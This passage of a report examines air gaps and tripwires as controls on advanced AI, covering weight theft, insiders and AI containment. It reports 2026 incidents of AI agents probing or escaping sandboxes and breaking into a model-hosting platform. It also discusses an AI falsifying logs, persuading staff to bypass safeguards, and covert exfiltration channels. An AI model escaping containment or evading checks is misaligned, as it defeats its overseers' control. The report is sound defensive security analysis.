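# Air gaps and tripwires as security measures for advanced AI systems

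## What air gaps and tripwires are, and the threats they answer

An air gap physically separates a computer or small network from all other networks, so that no cable or radio connects it to an outside machine. A tripwire is an automatic check that raises an alarm or stops the system when a preset condition is met. Both come from ordinary computer security, where armies and power companies have used them for decades. Developers of advanced AI now have two reasons to want them. Their models are worth stealing, and in 2026 some of those models acted outside the limits their developers had set.

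An air gap keeps a machine off every network. Lottery operators often draw their numbers on such a machine, so somebody who wants to rig the draw from another country would have to get into the room. The operators, in turn, have to carry results out and software updates in by hand. A tripwire detects suspicious activity and triggers a response. Banks use one when they let a payment card work more or less anywhere but run a program that checks each payment as it arrives. If someone uses the same card to buy lunch in Lisbon and, twenty minutes later, a watch in Seoul, the program blocks the card and sends the owner a message.

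An air gap prevents any attack that needs a network, including one nobody has thought of, whether or not anyone is watching. A tripwire detects only the kinds of event that its designers described beforehand, and only once the event has begun. It also needs a person to answer the alarm or a switch to halt the machine. A tripwire doesn't affect honest users until it fires, whereas an air gap hinders their work every day. A late alarm is more useful against harm that can be reversed, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank can refund, than against harm that can't, such as the copying of a file.

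By the standard definition, two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and any data that passes between them is moved by hand. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is part of a discussion of that wording at the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of web security certificates agree on their rules. One proposal was to add the words "or wirelessly". Read literally, the original wording could cover a machine with its network cable unplugged but its Wi-Fi on.

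Others use the term more broadly. TechTarget, a technology publisher, lists "logical air gaps", which separate systems on the same network with measures such as encryption and access rules. The *logical perimeter* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives "air gap" as the usual name for the point where a suitable authority reviews a system's output. In this report, an air gap is always physical, because the logical kind depends on software, which has bugs.

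### Weights, agents, sandboxes and egress

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model does its task well. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model on computers where the developer cannot enforce its rules.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A program passes the model's text to a tool such as a command line or web browser, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. This loop is how a written instruction to delete some old files leads to their deletion.

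Developers mostly run agents in a sandbox, where software rather than physical separation confines the program. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes two common sorts. In one, the operating system lets a program use only a stated list of files and other resources. In the other, a virtual machine runs a second operating system inside the first, with limited control of the real hardware. Sandboxes are convenient because a developer can leave chosen connections open, but their security record is poor. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy looked up the major sandboxing and virtualisation products in a public database of software flaws. Every product they checked had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years.

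Egress means data or connections leaving a protected environment. A stolen copy of the weights has to leave by some route, and so does an agent's command to a computer elsewhere. Staff watching for theft and staff watching for a misbehaving agent therefore monitor much of the same traffic.

### Three threats and two directions

Outsiders may want to steal or sabotage the model. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues expected any laboratory with a working prototype of a very capable system to attract espionage. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky adds that a state that steals the weights of a model with strong hacking skills may find the next generation easier to steal.

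An insider may help. The insider could be an accomplice of a foreign intelligence service or, in a case that Babcock and colleagues raise, an employee who deliberately releases the AI for ideological reasons. Air gaps are particularly vulnerable to insiders because, by definition, people carry data across them by hand, and the insider may be one of those people.

The AI system itself may act outside its limits, even without hostile intent. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues imagined an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks) whose only aim is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and reach scores that are impossible in ordinary play. A thorough enough system might find the same bugs, then look for more in the software that runs the game to try to raise its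 score further. By then it would be running code directly on someone's server, still only to get a higher score.

A barrier against outsiders has to stop attackers who start with no access. The model weights they want to steal are a file, which can't help them get in or take it out. The defenders trust the people and programs inside, and they try to leave few ways in and make it hard to copy a large file out.

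When the threat is the AI system itself, the barrier has to keep something in, and most of those assumptions fail. The system is already inside and running code, perhaps on hardware it can alter, and it may get a great many attempts. An ordinary office firewall blocks incoming connections and permits outgoing ones, so it gives decent protection against an outsider but almost none against a program inside that opens the connection itself.

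Advanced AI also adds to the list of things to guard. Babcock and colleagues argue that an air gap alone is not enough, because disconnection "does nothing to protect the integrity of tests being performed" and leaves the monitoring systems and the hardware open to tampering. The tests need protection because a system under test, unlike a thief, might have an interest in passing them.

Karnofsky lists security for model weights, against outsiders who may have help from insiders, as one kind of protection and assurance against "rogue" AI as another. The two threats can overlap, because, as he also suggests, a highly persuasive AI system could possibly talk employees into bypassing the company's safeguards, which would make them insiders acting for the AI. Babcock and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that few people need to deal with such a system directly, because a laboratory can screen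 and train them carefully, though those people would also face the cleverest manipulation.

### From Lampson's note to the agents of 2026

The inward-facing problem is much older than any AI system that could pose it. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program on a shared computer. The customer wants the program's results but does not want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that wrong answers are at least evidence that the program has done its job badly, whereas a leak will generally leave no sign. He called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

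He sorted the ways a program can leak information into three kinds. It can leave data in storage that someone else reads later. It can misuse a legitimate channel, and his example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and whose figures can encode a message. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the message to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. The program can also use a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the whole computer is. That signal is noisy, but codes from information theory will get a message through, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect isn't zero.

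"Total isolation", under which a confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical" because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed letting a confined program call others, provided the customer also confines any that he does not trust. The trusted programs must then block every channel themselves, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking them would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much could leak.

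An air gap is about as close as a working organisation can get to total isolation, and it faces the same objection that it is impractical. The replacement rule is relevant to indirect paths, which are a serious weakness when confining agents. An indirect path is a route to the outside through a permitted service that itself has outside access. Lampson also hints at the tripwire when he writes that a misbehaving program "may well be trapped as a result of an attempt to escape".

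In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea of an alarm to AI, suggesting tripwires that would monitor an advanced system and shut it down if it seemed to be behaving dangerously. Two years later, Babcock and colleagues combined the barrier and the alarm in one specification. Their "container" for an AI under test must close unintended channels in and out, keep the system from falsifying its own logs, and run checks that halt the system if it leaves its bounds. The system must be unable to remove those checks or study them closely. The alarm is included because any single barrier may have a flaw, and developers who notice a partial break-out can stop the system before it builds on its progress.

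They also pointed out that the tests for whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. But they thought that an AGI clever enough to worry about might be many decades away, and that the research of 2016 needed only cheap, light measures.

The problem became practical ten years later, with AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, but a newer model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. News also came that month that OpenAI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security specialists had concluded that tests of the most capable models might now need an air gap.

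The developers have since moved some way in that direction. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October. OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without internet access because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In August, OpenAI had already written of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter standards.

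In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI admits that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now combines sandboxes and virtual machines with network perimeters that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and it monitors the models as a separate layer. The perimeters serve nearly the same purpose as an air gap, but OpenAI describes them as network and cloud controls, which makes them closer to TechTarget's "logical" air gap than to a machine with no link at all.

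### The other meaning of "tripwire"

Policy writers also use "tripwire" for a level of capability. Karnofsky ties his to a commitment that if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. The developer describes the capability in advance, tests new models for it, and treats a strong enough result as the trigger. His six candidates include the ability to guide a non-expert through making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research. Easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them, so he would pair each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use for the decision. OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek, the company's internal evaluations indicated that its coming model Astra might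 reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. In response to this and to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and delayed training. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, and a developer checks it at intervals. This report uses "tripwire" in its older security sense, an alarm on what a system is actually doing while it runs.

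## How an air gap works and what it stops

An operator has to find out what a computer is connected to before cutting it off from every network. *DG-5061, Revision 1*, a 2022 draft of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to cyber security at reactors, describes how to do this. Staff start at the device they want to protect and trace every communication line to its end. If they can't follow a cable all the way, they may test it electrically instead, for example with a digital voltmeter. They also check the systems the device depends on, such as power, ventilation and fire suppression, and sort out any connection missing from the records.

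Radio links are harder to find than cables. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, covers the computers that run physical machinery, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies point out that an unsecured radio link may be part of the network's edge even if it is missing from the network diagrams. A purchased product may also contain devices that its documentation doesn't mention.

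The next step is to physically remove the network hardware, which software can't reverse. Most laptops have a Wi-Fi card, and many machines also have Bluetooth or a mobile-phone modem. An administrator can switch these off in the settings, but a program with enough control over the machine may be able to switch them back on, which matters a great deal if that program is what the operator is worried about.

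The machine then needs a room that outsiders can't walk into. For industrial sites, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends walls, guards and locked cabinets, along with cameras and badge readers, which mostly record who came in rather than keep people out. NIST is also concerned about uneven protection, since an intruder who breaks the lone padlock on a remote site's network equipment may get into part of the control network from there. Many operators also ban phones from the room because a phone has a radio, camera and microphone.

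Some operators also shield the room. Every running computer gives off faint radio waves, heat and sound, and a receiver close enough may pick up useful information from them. Governments call their protection against this TEMPEST, an old code name. The usual measures are a Faraday cage (a closed metal enclosure that blocks most radio waves but does little against sound), filters on the power line, and enough distance that any leaked signal is too weak to read. Shielding is expensive, and many air-gapped systems don't have it.

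### Moving data across the gap

People still have to give an air-gapped computer tasks and collect the results, most simply by carrying files on a disc or USB drive. Staff copy the file, scan it on a separate computer, then carry it to the air-gapped computer and load it. For very sensitive systems, an analyst may study the file first or retype it by hand so that nothing hidden in the original is transferred.

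When plant staff update a device behind a one-way link, the NRC wants them to check that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. A common test for alteration is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Both checks can fail if attackers have got into the supplier's own systems, because the malware may be new and the signature genuine. Attackers can also target the computer that scans updates for malware. *DG-5103, Proposed Rev 1 to RG 5.96*, an NRC draft from June 2026, uses such a scanner as its example of a system that does no critical work itself but could harm the systems that do.

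Carrying drives is too slow for a company that wants to monitor its turbines minute by minute. A data diode automates the transfer, in one direction only. The simplest kind is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no hardware can send anything back. A mistake in a firewall's settings can open a two-way connection, but the NCSC notes that a diode rules this out because its hardware fixes the direction.

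Most network software needs replies, however. The sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts, and the receiver then acknowledges each batch of data. A diode blocks these replies, so manufacturers put a computer on each side. The one on the sending side replies to local programs in place of the distant receiver and sends the data across. The one on the receiving side rebuilds the files or database for the users there. The US Naval Research Laboratory built a variant, the Network Pump, that lets acknowledgements back along a narrow return path. It works with more kinds of software, but attackers who control both sides could use the timing of the acknowledgements as a covert channel of the sort Lampson described in 1973.

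The operator chooses the diode's direction according to what needs protecting. A dam operator wants people downstream to see how much water is coming but doesn't want anyone outside to control the floodgates, so the diode points outward. An intelligence agency that wants to read the news without leaking its secrets points the diode inward. But an outward diode wouldn't stop theft of model weights, and an inward one lets in any malware that arrives with the news. Strictly speaking, a network with a diode isn't air-gapped, since a physical link exists.

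A guard handles data that has to go both ways or needs a check before release. It takes each message apart and passes on only what meets its rules, which may cover the sender, format, security label, signature and a list of forbidden phrases. In one early guard, from the late 1970s, a human reviewed email before it left a classified system. A firewall mainly controls which services may communicate, whereas a guard checks what they send. Builders keep the checking part of a guard small and separate so that a failure elsewhere in the guard can't let data skip the check.

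The NCSC calls a full set of such controls a Cross Domain solution. It doesn't count a setup in which a diode brings in untrusted files and ordinary software on the trusted side cleans them, because a malicious file may be able to exploit flaws in that software. At a minimum, the NCSC expects hardware to verify the structure of the files. A good guard can confirm that a spreadsheet has numbers in the right columns, but it can't detect whether somebody chose those numbers to carry a message, which was Lampson's difficulty with the bill.

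### A scale of isolation

The table lists several arrangements between an ordinary office network and a shielded room, from weakest to strongest. A proxy is a program that makes approved requests on behalf of the programs inside the network.

| Arrangement | What an attacker must do | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall: rules decide which traffic may pass | Find a mistake in the rules or a flaw in the firewall, or misuse traffic that the rules allow | Little, apart from the time to maintain the rules |
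| Sandbox with a permitted proxy | Misuse the proxy or a service behind it (an indirect path), or find a flaw in the sandbox | Free use of the internet; someone has to maintain a list of approved services |
| No network route: the cables remain, but the settings give traffic no way out | Change the settings, or find a flaw in the software that enforces them | Live outside data, online services and most remote support |
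| Physically separate network | Use a person, a carried file, a tampered device or stray emissions | Automatic updates, all remote support and quick transfers |
| Separate and shielded network | Use a person, a carried file or a tampered device, with little help from emissions | Everything above, plus the cost of the room and the freedom to bring in equipment |

The biggest gain in isolation comes from replacing a network that has no route to the outside with one that is physically separate. Firewalls, sandboxes and routing rules all depend on correct software, so a single zero-day or careless change can restore the connection in seconds, whereas someone has to physically reconnect a separate network. OpenAI's new perimeters seem to work by removing the route, which is much stronger than a sandbox with a proxy but leaves the network physically connected.

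NIST describes firewalls as typically the main protection for industrial devices. It finds that operators differ considerably in how strictly they control outgoing traffic, and some hardly restrict it. It advises making the outgoing rules as strict as the incoming ones, which is even more relevant when the suspected threat is a program inside the firewall. NIST also accepts that software separation is sometimes not enough and that safety may require physical separation.

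### Where organisations use it

Governments use air gaps to keep classified networks apart from unclassified ones. Staff call the more secret network the high side and the other the low side. Under the usual policy, moving a file to the high side is fairly easy, but moving one to the low side takes a much stricter procedure because the file might contain secrets. People who need material at several levels may need several computers, and around 2001 a desk in the US intelligence services could have as many as six.

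Industrial operators often have the opposite priority. A pump's readings are rarely secret, but a false command to the pump could hurt someone, so operators restrict incoming data more than outgoing data. The NRC's 2022 draft guide describes an acceptable design for a nuclear plant with five levels of security, one inside another. The systems most important to safety and security are in Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers to enforce this in hardware, with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other. Gavrilas's *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* informed the commissioners that the NRC had published the final guide on 3 February 2023. In 2013 a working group led by France's cyber-security agency allowed only one-way technology, not firewalls,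 to connect the most critical industrial networks, such as those for railway switching, to less critical ones.

Individual devices in a plant can be more isolated than that. The NRC regards having no digital links between a device and any other as a way to meet many of its requirements, and it mentions analogue signals as one means of avoiding such links. For instance, a control room can read a pressure from the strength of an electric current, which carries no files or software updates.

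Offline signing keys are a simpler case. A company that issues web security certificates uses a root key to certify all its other keys. Anyone who stole the root key could impersonate many websites, so the CA/Browser Forum requires these companies to keep the systems that hold root keys offline or air-gapped. This works well because root keys are rarely needed. Staff may take one out a few times a year, in front of witnesses, to sign a handful of files.

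Air gaps protect backups in a similar way. NIST recommends keeping several layers of backups, with recent copies within easy reach for everyday failures and secure copies for recovering from a major incident such as a ransomware attack. In such an attack, criminals scramble an organisation's files and demand payment. Ransomware that spreads over a network can scramble any backup it can reach. A copy on a disconnected drive survives, but it won't include changes made since the drive was last connected.

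An air gap suits root keys and backups because people seldom need them. It is much harder to maintain around a power station, or a computing cluster on which hundreds of researchers run experiments all day, because these constantly need to take in data and send out results.

### Which attacks disappear and which remain

An air gap stops remote intrusion, even by an attacker with a zero-day, because there is no connection to attack through. Malware that gets inside another way also can't contact its operators. On an ordinary network, intruders often install a program that connects back to them for instructions, so they can spend weeks exploring the network and changing their plans. Behind an air gap, the malware has to contain all its instructions from the start, and its operators may never learn whether it worked.

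An air gap also stops bulk copying over the network. A link of one gigabit per second moves a terabyte in a little over two hours. Without a link, a thief has to get a drive to the machine and then out of the building. But a terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the defence depends on locks, searches and the people who are allowed in.

The NRC states that a data diode alone isn't adequate protection. An attacker can bypass it through the supply chain, portable media, wireless links or physical access. A properly built air gap eliminates the wireless links but not the other three routes.

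Supply-chain tampering can occur before equipment arrives, and it can affect even machines that have no computer in them. The NRC gives the example of a digital tool that plant staff use to calibrate an analogue safety system. If someone has compromised the tool at its source, it may miscalibrate the system and weaken its protection, even though no attacker ever touched the plant's network. Similarly, staff can carry in a malicious update while believing they are doing routine maintenance. Once the tampered item is in place, the sabotage needs no messages in or out, so cutting the network doesn't interrupt it.

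Authorised staff are even harder to guard against, because those who carry the drives have a key to the room and a good idea of what the scanner looks for. Operators can log each transfer and require two people to make it, which makes misuse riskier for anyone who tries it, but they still have to give someone access.

An intruder who crosses an air gap may face fairly weak defenses inside. According to NIST, anyone inside the perimeter of a conventional network is usually trusted and often gets broad access, and boundary devices don't stop movement between machines within a zone. The NRC suggests putting fewer critical systems in each zone, so that a single breach doesn't reach them all. The recorded crossings of air gaps used several of the routes that an air gap leaves open.

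### What it costs to run

The most regular drawback of an air gap is that it delays security updates. A connected computer can download them overnight, but staff have to carry them to an air-gapped one. Industrial operators then have to wait for a suitable time to install them. NIST advises them to test patches on a separate system and install them during scheduled maintenance, but some plants run almost without a break. Until the update is installed, the machine still has a publicly known flaw.

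Some operators stop patching altogether. The NCSC calls it "self-established obsolescence" when an organisation decides not to update a device and leaves it with a known weakness. It advises treating obsolete products as untrusted and never using them to enforce security. An air gap makes an attack less likely to reach a system, but the late patches that come with it make an attack that does reach the system more likely to succeed. The official guidance gives no figures for either effect, so an operator has to judge the balance case by case. The gap probably improves security overall if staff keep up with updates, but it may not if they treat it as a reason to skip them.

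An air gap also rules out remote support. When a turbine controller fails, the manufacturer's engineer has to travel to the site or talk someone through the repair by telephone. The NCSC's compromise is a brokered connection, in which the engineer connects to an intermediary computer in a separate, guarded part of the network. That computer relays the session to the device and records it, and the operator opens the connection only for as long as the job takes. This is sensible for a plant that needs outside help, but the plant no longer has an air gap.

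Drawbacks like these create steady pressure to connect. According to NIST, engineers originally designed industrial systems to run without outside connections, and operators have since tied them into business networks and cloud services to save money and react faster. The NCSC also cites live analysis, remote monitoring and predictive maintenance as benefits. Managers see these benefits every month, but nobody sees the attacks that an air gap prevented. Eight agencies from seven countries have written guidance on how to connect such systems safely, which suggests that they expect most operators to connect.

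To slow this down, the NCSC wants a written business case for every new link, stating why the operator needs it, what harm an attacker could do through it, how much risk is acceptable and which senior person is responsible. The NCSC also asks whether the link would make the system depend on outside services. For example, an operator may add a connection to send readings to head office, then let the billing system use it, then the maintenance contractor. If the operator later wants to disconnect it during an attack, the plant may no longer be able to run without it.

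## How air gaps have been crossed

Almost all the publicly known malware built to cross air gaps has travelled on USB drives. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed every framework it knew of that attackers had designed for air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of programs that work together, usually with one part on the isolated side and another on a connected machine. ESET counted 17 over about 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 ran on Windows and did some kind of spying. They all used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and none sent data out by sound, light, radio or heat.

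More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut or autorun files, which make Windows start a program as soon as someone plugs in a drive. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over ten years, but air-gapped machines tend to get such patches late.

With most of these frameworks, the attackers remotely infect an internet-connected computer at the same organisation, then rely on staff who unknowingly act as couriers when they carry drives between that computer and the isolated ones. A few frameworks have no part that runs on an internet-connected computer, and ESET infers that those needed a collaborator on site. About half of the 17 could only send data out, so the attackers couldn't change the malware's instructions once it was inside.

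### Removable media

In 2008 a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) called agent.btz got into the classified networks of the US military. Lynn (2010), then Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the official account in *Defending a New Domain*. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, and that the infection began when somebody inserted the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm then spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers to date. At a talk reported by CHDS, a US homeland security school, he said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

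Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, notes that the worm was a variant of one that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk category the year before. Even so, the military needed nearly 14 months to remove it, and banned flash drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. An organisation that can't count its computers can't trace their connections either, and tracing connections is the first step in the NRC's procedure for isolating a device.

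Much about the case is still disputed. Lynn told Shachtman that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service but wouldn't say which one. Some of the officers who worked on the clean-up were reluctant to blame any government. The Washington Times (2010) reported that some US intelligence officials suspected China, and there was also much talk about Russia. It isn't clear whether any secrets got out. The military's secret and top-secret networks had only very limited connections to the internet, and the worm would have needed one of those to send anything out. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the first sign of trouble was a signal from deep inside the classified network, where the program was trying to contact its creator.

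Because of those thin connections, agent.btz shows a drive defeating a nearly isolated network rather than a fully isolated one.

Stuxnet is the best-known case of physical damage caused by crossing an air gap. It sabotaged the equipment that controlled the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which it probably reached in 2009. It then spread well beyond Natanz, which is how a Belarusian antivirus company came to find it on a customer's computer in June 2010. Outside analysts have estimated that it destroyed around a thousand centrifuges, though Iran admitted to much less damage. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. They also agree that a USB drive probably carried it into the plant, but differ on whether the person who brought it in was a recruited agent or an unwitting contractor.

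ESET counts Stuxnet as spying because the malware also collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected, according to a company statement quoted by SecurityWeek. But the sabotage is more worrying for anyone who relies on an air gap, because a spy still has to get the data back out, which gives defenders a second chance to stop the attack.

A more recent case involves GoldenJackal, researchers' name for a spying group active since at least 2019. ESET reported in 2024 that the group had used one set of tools for reaching air-gapped machines at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, starting in August 2019, and a second, more flexible set against a government body in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. Both attacks targeted confidential files. ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years, because attacking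 an isolated network takes far more resources than attacking a connected one.

ESET never found out how the attackers first got in. In the embassy case, it saw a program on a connected computer that collected stolen files from USB drives, but it had to infer the existence of another program that copied the files onto the drives. ESET doesn't attribute the group to any state, and one weak clue in the code suggests that some of its developers speak Russian.

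Another sign of continuing work on such malware is WispRider, which the security company Check Point reported in June 2023 and Guri (2024) mentions in *Mind The Gap*, a survey of attacks on air-gapped networks. The program spreads by USB drive and could therefore reach isolated systems, though Guri doesn't say that it reached any.

### Insiders, suppliers and forgotten links

An insider doesn't need malware to cross an air gap. Guri's examples include Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010, and Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked files from the National Security Agency in 2013. Both had permission to use the systems they copied from, and Snowden reportedly used portable storage devices.

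Manning's case also shows how hard it is to close this route. The emptywheel blog post *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* points out that she was suspected of copying entire databases to removable media after the military had supposedly cracked down on it because of the agent.btz worm. The ban covered flash drives, which had carried the worm, but Manning used a rewritable CD. Military staff still had a legitimate need to move files, and some computers could still write to a disc.

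Tampering by suppliers is harder to assess. Lynn warned that attackers could insert malicious code into software during development or hide a back door in a computer chip, and said the US military had already found counterfeit hardware in systems it had bought. Guri treats the supply chain as a main way in. He cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders added malicious code to a software company's product, but that attack is known for its effects on connected networks. Neither author describes a confirmed crossing of an air gap by this route. Natanz comes close if the contractor version of the Stuxnet story is correct, since the malware would have arrived with a firm that worked for the plant.

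That is only weak evidence that such tampering is rare. Lynn says the tampering is almost impossible to detect, and a sabotaged chip looks much like one that failed on its own.

A forgotten or unofficial connection can also undo an air gap. Guri lists configuration errors among the ways in but gives no recorded case. This may be partly because investigators who find an old modem or an undocumented cable are likely to conclude that the network was never air-gapped, and so don't count the incident as a crossing. The nearest example among the main cases is the thin internet connections of the US classified networks, which mattered only for the worm's way out. Such failures could be much more common than recorded, since the military struggled even to count its computers.

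### Sound, light, radio and heat

Researchers have found many ways for malware to send data from a computer with no network connection. In each case, the malware makes some part of the machine give off a signal that varies in a pattern, and a receiver turns the pattern back into ones and zeros. These are covert channels in Lampson's sense. Much of the research comes from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel.

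Published distances and speeds vary enormously. *LED-it-GO* (2017), by Guri and two colleagues, compares the radio, acoustic, optical and thermal methods known at the time. *SPECTER* (2026), by Choi, Jung and Yoon, adds magnetic and electrical methods, as well as its own, which varies the power supply to a USB port. The longest acoustic link, from an experiment cited in *DiskFiltration* (2016), covered 19.7 metres at 20 bits a second. The table combines these figures. Its last column gives the time needed to send 256 bits, a common size for an encryption key, at the slowest and fastest rates in each class.

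| Class of signal | Reported distance | Reported rate | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic (radio) | About 5–10 metres | 1 to 4,800 bits a second | 4 minutes to less than 0.1 seconds |
| Optical | Line of sight | 15 to 4,000 bits a second | 17 seconds to less than 0.1 seconds |
| Acoustic, using speakers | About 15–20 metres | 10 to 166 bits a second | 26 to 1.5 seconds |
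| Acoustic, using fan or disk noise | No more than about 15 metres | 900 to 10,000 bits an hour | 17 to 1.5 minutes |
| Electrical, through mains wiring | A sensor on the power line | 10 to 1,000 bits a second | 26 to 0.3 seconds |
| Magnetic | A phone close by | Up to 5 bits a second | At least 51 seconds |
| USB power | A phone on the same port, or line of sight | 0.2 to 1 bit a second | 21 to 4 minutes |
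| Thermal | 40 centimetres | 1 to 8 bits an hour | 11 days to 32 hours |

All of these are laboratory figures, and the longest distance and highest rate in a row may come from different experiments. The sources also sometimes give different figures for the same method. The 4,800 bits a second for radio, for example, seems to belong to a method that Choi and colleagues list at 160 to 640.

Keys are the obvious target because they are so short. At 10 bits a second, a 256-bit key takes about 26 seconds to transmit. If the thief already has a copy of the files that the key protects, stealing the key may be worth as much as stealing the files themselves. But a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, would take about 25 years at 10 bits a second and 23 days at 4,000, and the weights of a large AI model run to many gigabytes.

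For any of this to work, malicious code must already be running on the isolated computer, and somebody must have a receiver within range. The method of Choi and colleagues needs administrator rights, the highest level of control over a machine. In their radio experiment, the antenna was touching the USB cable. Their other methods need a charging phone or a view of a device attached to the computer, and may cause notifications or interruptions that a person at the desk would notice. In one of Guri's scenarios the receiver is a phone belonging to a malicious insider or visitor on the other side of a wall. So an emission is mostly a way out for attackers who have already solved the problem of getting in. (An AI system that is itself the threat is inside from the start, though it can also simply write messages to the people who read its output.)

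Defenders can slow these channels or shorten their range, but closing them all is difficult. Some organisations remove the speakers from sensitive computers, so researchers turned to the noise of fans and disks, which is slower but can still deliver a key within 20 minutes. Guri describes magnetic methods that work through a Faraday cage, although *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) notes that magnetic channels are usually slow. Monitoring for suspicious signals might help, but Guri warns that ordinary electronic noise causes many false alarms, and that malware with enough control over a computer can evade detection software running on it.

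Keeping phones and visitors away from the machines is a cheaper defence, and the short range of these attacks suggests it would help a lot. *SATAn* (2022) reports a radio link of just over a metre, and the full title of *COVID-bit* (2022) includes a warning to stay at least two metres away. But a ban on phones may not be enough, since *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver.

### The crossings nobody has counted

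Carried media and people account for nearly all publicly known crossings, while crossings by emissions have mainly been demonstrated in laboratories. ESET mentions alleged uses of emissions in real attacks, but says that nobody has publicly analysed and confirmed one. However, this count can include only crossings that somebody noticed.

Detection can take years. SecurityWeek reports that one of the frameworks, USBStealer, existed by 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. The embassy attack in Belarus went unreported for about five years. Security companies find most new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, but ESET acknowledges that air-gapped machines send none.

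The way the main cases were found also biases the record toward USB drives. Analysts noticed agent.btz because it was trying to send a signal out. Stuxnet turned up on a computer outside the plant, and ESET saw GoldenJackal's tools at work on connected machines. A USB drive carried back and forth across an air gap leaves traces on connected computers, where somebody may find them, while a radio signal to a spy's phone leaves none there. Even if attackers had used both methods equally often, most known cases would still involve USB drives.

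ESET also counted only malware with a covert way of getting data out of an isolated system or communicating with it, which leaves out purely destructive programs and insiders who copy files by hand. It had only 17 frameworks. Even if these were a random sample of all such malware, they couldn't rule out that around one in six programs used emissions. If the true share were 16%, the chance of finding none in 17 would be 0.84 to the power of 17, or about 5%.

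Three of the 17 frameworks avoid much of the bias because they are known from Vault 7, a 2017 leak of CIA documents, and would be known whether or not a victim had ever noticed them. ESET has never found a copy of any of them in use. All three used USB drives. This is a very small sample from one agency, but it supports the idea that well-funded attackers really do prefer drives.

Attackers also have practical reasons to prefer drives to emissions. To send data out through a computer's emissions, they first have to get malware inside, usually by having someone carry it in on a drive. That drive can often carry the stolen files out again, many thousands of times faster and without a spy near the building. Emissions become attractive mainly when the defenders let drives and other media in but strictly control what leaves, and when the secret is small. The better an organisation controls its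 drives, the less it can rely on past attacks on organisations with weaker controls to predict how it might be attacked.

ESET recommends dealing with the methods that real malware has used before worrying about the theoretical ones. This is surely right for most operators, since shielding the walls is a poor use of money if staff can plug in any drive they like. The advice is less convincing for the few that guard a short and extremely valuable secret, such as a root signing key. They could lose it in under a minute through one of the theoretical methods, and the theft would probably leave no evidence, so it would not appear in counts of real attacks.

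## Isolation against theft of model weights

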